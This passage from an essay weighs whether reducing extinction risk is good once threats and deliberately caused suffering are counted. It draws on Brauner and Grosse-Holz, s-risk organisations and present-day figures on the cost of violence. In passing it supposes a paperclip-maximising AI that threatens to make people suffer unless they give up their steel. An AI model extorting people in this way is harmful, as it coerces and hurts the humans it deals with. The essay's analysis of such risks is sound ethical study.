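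Brauner and Grosse-Holz give the most detailed reasoning in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. On most views that don't focus strongly on preventing bad things, they expect a future in which humanity's descendants settle space to be better than one without them, because few agents will want exactly what we hate. The range of possible goals is vast, so an agent that doesn't share our values will probably be indifferent to them. For example, an AI that wants only paperclips has no particular aversion to flourishing lives.

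Threats weaken this argument, because an indifferent agent can gain by acting like a hostile one. The paperclip AI doesn't care whether people flourish, but it could threaten to make them suffer unless they hand over their steel. Brauner and Grosse-Holz recognise that blackmail could lead agents to create minds designed to suffer, but they expect this to involve few resources because uncooperative acts are bad for everyone.

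Threats could still happen even though they are bad for everyone. War is also bad for everyone, and Fearon explained why it happens anyway. This shared harm is a better reason to expect powerful groups to try to prevent threats, since most of them would gain by doing so.

The ratio of 40 to 1 is part of a rough calculation for people who care only about preventing harm. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume a 20% chance that the universe already contains things that matter morally, some of them in a bad state. If it does, they suppose future agents would spend a quarter of their altruistic resources on improving the condition of those things. On average, then, about 5% of the resources that people spend on altruistic or opposite aims would go to reducing existing harm, and about 2.5% would go to creating new harm. On these figures, humanity's survival prevents twice as much harm as it causes. They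 call this an upper bound, because the universe may not contain enough existing harm for altruists to spend that much on reducing it.

The 2.5% covers only people who want others to suffer. Extortionists mostly want something else, so they would add to it. If executed threats consumed another 2.5%, the harm future agents cause would equal the harm they prevent, and humanity's survival would no longer look good to people who care only about preventing bad outcomes.

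Brauner and Grosse-Holz support the ratio by observing that most people would prefer everyone to be happy if this required no sacrifice, and that societies ban hurting people but don't ban helping them. If 5% of a society wanted to make some group suffer and 95% objected, laws would probably keep the share who did so below 5%. Brauner and Grosse-Holz admit that the balance is hard to quantify. Their 2.5% roughly fits the survey that Althaus reported if only a tenth of the respondents counted as serious supporters of endless punishment meant it. But people who want others to suffer may control a larger or smaller share of resources than their share of the population, and rulers may be crueller than those they rule.

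Threats carried out with a small share of resources could still do great harm, because the suffering would be deliberate. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, like Shulman, think that minds designed only to feel could produce far more experience from the same resources than ordinary minds, perhaps orders of magnitude more. A threatener who built such minds could therefore cause more suffering than a far larger share of resources would cause incidentally among animals or digital workers.

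Other writers are less optimistic. Pilz, Bergman and colleagues, in a reply to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, describe why reducing the risk of extinction could do more harm than good in expectation. The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that astronomical suffering could come about in many independent ways, so the total risk could be substantial even if each is very unlikely. With ten independent routes that each have a 1% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 9.6%. But the routes probably aren't independent, since a lawless future would make several of them more likely at once. Threats are also only part of the total risk.

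The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* sorts the causes of s-risks into side effects of large projects, natural processes and deliberate harm, which includes threats, sadism and revenge. The Center for Reducing Suffering gives the example of an escalating war in which the sides could threaten worst-case outcomes to make each other yield. Neither source includes an estimate of how much of the total risk comes from threats.

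### What violence costs today

The Center for Reducing Suffering also argues that the mechanisms behind such suffering are familiar, even if the scale would be new. If so, we can roughly check guesses about s against the present. These figures are approximate and measure different things.

| Present-day measure | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Military spending, 2024 | 2.5% of world output |
| Spending on nuclear weapons, 2024 | 0.1% of world output |
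| All violence, including the cost of preventing it, 2024 | 11.6% of world output |
| Ransomware payments that Chainalysis could trace, 2025 | Less than 0.001% of world output |
| Deaths in twentieth-century wars | 2% of all deaths in that century |

The first figure is from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, and the second is from the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which has an interest in publicizing the expense. The Institute for Economics and Peace, a think tank, calculated the third. Nearly three quarters of its total is spending on armed forces and internal security. That leaves about 3% of world output for everything else, including war, murder and other crime, so the damage from war alone must be smaller. A long-run s of 1% is therefore not absurdly high or low by present standards.

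Most military spending is meant to make threats and resist them without a fight, so it belongs in neither s nor e. It would enter the formula as a third loss, with no extra weight for bads. If the galaxies' owners went on spending 2.5% of their resources on deterrence, they would lose 2.5 points, which is more than they would lose to executed threats at s = 1% and w = 1. Ransomware payments are small partly because most victims' data isn't worth much and many refuse to pay. They also don't include protection rackets or anything that states extract from each other.

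Present-day figures could overstate the long-run loss. Much of today's violence is ordinary crime, or war that better information and enforceable agreements might prevent. Some of the spending protects people from threats that a lasting settlement could remove. War also mostly destroys things that people can rebuild, whereas the formula assumes that threateners use resources to cause the worst suffering they can.

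For the same reason, the figures could understate it. Bombing a house harms the people inside as well as destroying property, but output statistics barely register their suffering. Military planners also aim to win and seldom look for what would hurt the enemy most per dollar. An extortionist would look for that, so the same share of resources could do many times the damage.

A single year's death toll also leaves out the risk of rare disasters. About 160,000 people died in wars and other organised violence in 2024. The experts whom Williams and colleagues surveyed put the risk of a nuclear catastrophe at about 0.24% a year. If such a catastrophe killed 100 million people, that risk would add about 240,000 expected deaths a year, more than the number who died in 2024.
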